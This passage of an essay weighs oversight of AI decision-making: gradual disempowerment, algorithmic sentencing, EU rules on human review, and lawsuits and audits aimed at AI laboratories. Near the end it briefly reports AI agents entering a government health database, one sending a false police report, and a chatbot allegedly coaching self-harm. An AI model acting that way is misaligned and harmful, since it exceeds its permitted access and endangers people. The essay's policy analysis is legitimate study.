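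*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. A company that tested each agent separately might then find nothing alarming.

Evans and his co-authors propose keeping such societies in order through what they call institutional alignment. Companies now correct models through human feedback, much as a parent corrects a child, but the three doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They would rely instead on institutions with defined roles. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk scores that another branch of government uses.

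Such checks are worth having, but two auditing systems that run on the same underlying model will tend to miss the same unlawful rejections. A government that bought its auditing systems from the company it was auditing might therefore gain very little from them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most serious challenge to the hopeful version of the social view, while accepting nearly all of its premises. They agree that economies, states and cultures shape the future more than any individual does. They think these systems serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people's work. They think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

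In the United States, wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is equal to about 70 percent. Suppose AI did enough of the work to cut labour's share from $60 in every $100 to $20, and the government taxed AI profits to give households the missing $40. Households could buy as much as before, but they would depend more on the state for their income. They could no longer threaten to strike, and the government would no longer need their earnings to fund itself. Kulveit and his colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less.

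Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that limit. People could lose control without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms would hand decisions to AI because their rivals did, then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy, and in the worst they cannot afford land, energy or food.

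This argument exposes a gap in institutional alignment. Evans and his co-authors write that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Kulveit and his colleagues think it matters a great deal who fills them, because human officials can question an order and have to live under the laws they enforce. A jury of AI agents could follow every procedural rule and still remove one of the ways ordinary people restrain the state.

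The scenario depends on a series of plausible incentives, and nobody has measured how strong most of them are. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would organise, resist and come into conflict long before they lost their influence. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people may decline to walk through.

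Kulveit's team considered whether people would notice and stop the process, and answered that firms' growing wealth would help them overcome opposition. That explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would. More than 134,000 people have already signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so the assumption of a passive public looks doubtful. Jedlička instead expects a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Such a panic could happen even if machines never surpassed anyone.

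The two accounts lead to different predictions, and some of the evidence would be easy to collect. Kulveit and his colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of national income. Their account would gain support if these figures rose steadily and elections and strikes had little effect on them. If laws and boycotts brought the figures down, that would support Jedlička's account.

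### Companies and states as rivals

The visible competition today is between organisations. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several other top researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Axios reports that Google is supplying it with money and computing power. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of a rival laboratory, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. Jedlička describes an American complex of technology companies, investors and government agencies that treats leadership in AI as essential to military dominance, and a Chinese state that is spending heavily on AI, partly for military ends.

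Each of these rivals includes both people and machines, so "humans versus machines" is a wrong description of the present contest. It can also hide who is responsible. People at Google and OpenAI choose to automate research, and people in governments choose to fund those companies.

But competition between organisations can lead to the outcome that the phrase "humans versus machines" is meant to warn about. Suppose two insurers each use AI to settle claims and employ staff to review the AI's decisions. The yearly profits below are invented.

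| | Rival keeps its reviewers | Rival drops its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its reviewers | $10 million | $4 million |
| Firm drops its reviewers | $14 million | $7 million |

Each firm earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn $7 million instead of $10 million. Customers may gain from lower prices. Competition between the firms has removed people from the decisions without any machine forcing them out, and a firm that kept its reviewers while its rival dropped them would have given up $3 million a year.

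Competition pushes firms to dismiss human reviewers only where the reviewers cost more than they add. As long as reviewers catch enough of the machine's mistakes, a firm that dismisses them will face lawsuits and lose customers. As the machines improve, firms have less reason to keep reviewers, because the reviewers' false alarms begin to outnumber their corrections. Dismissing them then makes decisions more accurate as well as helping the firm compete.

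Competition also offers some protection. Evans and his co-authors appeal to the American founders' principle that power must check power, and several competing AI companies are harder for one person or system to capture than a monopoly. But competitors check one another's market power, which is different from protecting the public's power over all of them. Tobacco companies, for example, competed fiercely for decades while jointly misleading their customers.

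A legislature could require both insurers to keep their reviewers, which would restore each insurer's $10 million, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. A general who insists that a person approve every strike has to either believe that the other side's generals do the same or accept that the other side's weapons will be faster.

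## Who should decide when a machine decides better?

Insurers and generals may believe that their rivals force them to use machines. Courts have no rivals, so a legislature can choose how much of a judge's work to give to machines. Criminal sentencing is therefore a good case for asking what should happen when a machine decides better than a person.

American courts have already faced a weaker version of the problem. The COMPAS program estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that makes COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so he could not check how the program had produced his score. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they also used their own discretion.

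Suppose a state replaced COMPAS with a program that predicted new crimes better than any judge. The state could leave the forecast to the program, but it would still have to decide what a sentence is for. Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and the program correctly gives one a 60 percent chance of offending again and the other 20 percent. A judge who thinks prison exists to protect the public would give the first man a longer sentence. A judge who thinks people deserve punishment only for what they have done would give both men the same sentence. A better forecast cannot settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the odds.

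Somebody has to choose a sentencing program's goal, and whoever chooses it gains power over every defendant. Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, told Pew Research Center that AI systems "will always work for someone". The program might work for the voters, for a governor who wants to look tough on crime, or for the company that sells it.

### Reasons to hand sentencing over

Worse decisions harm people. Suppose, with invented figures, that people whom the state's judges release early commit 1,000 serious assaults a year, and that the program could cut this to 800 while keeping the same number of people in prison. Keeping the judges would then mean 200 more assaults a year, and anyone who wants to keep them has to explain what the public gets in return.

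A program would also treat similar cases alike. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains that the public expects judges, police officers and social workers to apply the same rules to everyone and also to respond to each person's circumstances, which they cannot fully do at the same time. Studies that Green cites also found that judges with discretion often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

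A program's consistency can spread mistakes, because a flaw in it affects every courtroom in the state, while a harsh judge affects only her own cases. But a program's flaws are easier to find and fix, since anyone with the records can run it on 10,000 past cases and one correction applies everywhere.

### Reasons to keep a judge

Many people don't want a machine to judge them. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by people. These feelings may fade with familiarity. A more lasting objection is that voters or their representatives choose the judges and write the laws, but nobody elected the software company. However, a legislature could vote to adopt the program, publish its formula and repeal it later. Legislatures already do something similar when they fix a minimum sentence for a crime. Legitimacy therefore requires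 a public decision about the program, but not necessarily a person deciding every case.

Somebody must also answer for a wrongful sentence. A judge gives reasons in open court, and a higher court can correct her. Judges seldom suffer personally for their mistakes, so the defendant mainly gains an explanation and a chance of correction. A state could require the program's owner to provide both.

Loomis wanted the chance to contest his score. A file may include an arrest of another man with the same name, and if the formula is secret, the defendant cannot tell how much the error mattered. If the formula were public, he could correct the error and recalculate the score, which he can't do with a judge's impression of him. This is a strong argument against secret programs, but it gives little reason to reject machines in general.

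The best reason for caution is that some decisions are hard to reverse. An appeal can shorten a sentence but cannot give back years already served. Handing all sentencing to the program would also be hard to undo, because after twenty years the state would have few judges who had ever sentenced anyone. The state could guard against this by leaving a random tenth of cases to judges. With the invented figures, that would lead to about 20 more assaults a year, but judges would keep their skills and the state could keep comparing their decisions with the program's.

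Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, gave Pew Research Center a common rule of thumb, which is that people should have more control when the AI is more likely to be wrong and when a bad decision would do more harm. The rule doesn't clearly settle the hard case here, in which a program is seldom wrong but the stakes are high.

Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future expected that some societies would knowingly let machines decide, once they had seen machines do better in fair comparisons. He thought people would more often believe they were in control while choosing only from the options the software gave them. A judge would be in that position if the software offered sentences of two, three or four years but not probation.

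### Laws that require a person

European law already limits which decisions a state or company may leave to machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has several exceptions. According to Green, a separate directive puts similar limits on criminal law enforcement.

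Because of the word "solely", the article, read literally, no longer applies once a clerk glances at the output and presses a button. Data protection authorities say that a person's involvement must be meaningful and that a rubber stamp doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a risk score that judges almost always follow might itself count as the sentencing decision.

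The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but the existing article stands for now. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

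*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition cameras, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirmed 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9 percent would get past both. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match may do the most harm.

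These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and under the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The first group includes law enforcement systems and the second includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities that already use a system have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. A court could therefore keep using an old risk program for more than three and a half years without meeting Article 14.

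### Can people do what these laws ask?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight roles these documents describe.

London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as the matches actually were. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overruled programs that recommended release, and more defendants stayed in jail as a result. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

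Part of the trouble is that a government adopts a program because it forecasts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Some official guidance makes this worse by treating a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the program as a rubber stamp. Suppose the program is right in 99 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrules it in five to show that she is paying attention. At least four of those changes must be mistakes, because the program made only one.

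Green also objects that human oversight shifts blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics complained. With a person formally in charge, the officials who chose the system can take credit for its successes and leave front-line staff to answer for its failures.

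The Wisconsin court's reasoning was confused in a related way. It defended the use of COMPAS partly by saying that the judge would have given Loomis the same sentence without it. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a court that wants the benefit has to accept the program's influence on them.

Green's conclusion that people cannot do these jobs is too broad. He mentions Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors, and he regards better-designed oversight as an open question. In one promising design, officials make a preliminary decision before they see the program's advice. In three of the seven medical studies that Campagner and his colleagues counted, doctors were right more often than not when they overruled the AI.

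His evidence also concerns only one kind of oversight, in which a person judges each output as it appears. An appeal court may hear evidence that the program never had. An official with a stop button has to notice only that the program as a whole has gone wrong, which is easier than spotting one bad forecast in a hundred because complaints and outcomes accumulate over months. Article 14 is weakest where it relies on the reviewer to catch single errors, and more convincing where it gives someone the power to switch the system off.

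Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that any human checking works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the plan. Wisconsin would have had to show that seeing the scores improved judges' decisions before it gave the scores to judges.

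This is a sounder place for people to exercise control, because they can learn much more about a program from its record over thousands of cases than from any single output. But under this arrangement, only those who want a change have to offer proof. Judges working unaided have never had to prove that their sentences protect anyone. If the program would prevent 200 assaults a year, a two-year review would allow 400 assaults that it could have prevented. A state could prevent some of these by running a trial in some of its courts, as long as the public agreed first.

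### Stopping the machines or auditing them

Rules like these depend on people being able to withdraw a program that goes wrong. Those who expect a singularity doubt that this will always be possible, so they want to act before the most dangerous machines exist. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is consistent with that aim, as is a lawsuit that four nonprofit groups filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

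The groups rely on California's law against unfair competition. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) warns of a "runaway process" in which AI improves itself until nobody can control or understand it. It quotes the companies' own leaders at length and cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. A court can hold a software company accountable by ordering it to compensate a man who spent an extra year in prison, but that doesn't work if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. The case for control in advance therefore grows stronger as such a disaster becomes more plausible.

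A lawsuit is still an awkward way to get that control. A California judge has no authority over laboratories in China, and an order against five companies could let a sixth take the lead. The judge would also be deciding a question that Congress has passed no law on.

The White House has asked the companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, the same five companies and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. The auditors are due by 31 December and standards for the controls in January (Stan, *White House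 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Outside audits suit the partnership picture, in which people and machines keep working together and institutions correct both. Their value depends on details that the accord leaves open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets accounting rules, and regulators can punish an auditor who approves false accounts. Without similar rules, an AI company can replace an auditor it finds too strict.

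Evans and colleagues want AI systems to check one another. They think regulators without such systems will be as helpless as business graduates with spreadsheets trying to catch AI traders colluding. In sentencing, appeal judges see only the cases that defendants bring, while a court's own AI could examine every risk score in the state. It might find a pattern that no single appeal reveals, such as higher scores for one racial group than for others with the same records. People would still have to decide which differences are unjust.

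| Policy | Who could say no | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Scientists and the public, before anyone builds it | Rival states would have to agree |
| November 2026 lawsuit | A judge in San Francisco | It covers only five companies |
| White House accord | Each company's board | Voluntary, with no common test |
| Article 14 | The person who oversees the system | People often overrule machines in the wrong cases |
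| Green's institutional oversight | The public, before an agency uses an algorithm | Delay, even when the algorithm is better |
| AI systems that check one another | Whoever controls the checking system | The systems may share blind spots |

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Evans and his co-authors think that fear of a single giant mind leads to the wrong policies. People who fear a takeover can object that cheerful talk of partnership lulls the public while companies build something nobody can control. The *Science* essay offers no evidence that fear of superintelligence has displaced other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that idea in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. People who read about AI as a threat to human existence worried more about that threat, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators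 have limited time, however, so they may still have to choose which of these concerns to address.

In practice, many of the same people pursue both aims. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's suit over harm to children led to a request in September that the judge bar new OpenAI models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits' complaint includes warnings of extinction, but it also lists AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

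The policies are also similar. The 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. Green would keep a risk program out of court until the agency has shown that it works and the public has approved it. Both put the burden of proof on whoever wants to hand over power, and both require public consent. A person could support both without expecting a singularity, simply because they believe power is easier to give away than to recover.

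The aims do conflict over speed. Halting new models would delay better medical diagnosis and perhaps better sentencing. Someone who accepts Christiano's September estimate of a 15 percent chance of catastrophe within three years will think the delay worthwhile, while someone who puts the chance near zero will not. How courts and hospitals should use today's machines does not depend on which of them is right.

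Supporters of audits also have reason to take the fear of losing control seriously. An auditor who examined one court, hospital or bank at a time could rightly approve every program, because each made better decisions than the people it replaced, but nobody would have examined the programs' combined effect. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his colleagues fear could go unnoticed in this way. Governments could start by counting how many of their own decisions are made mostly by AI.
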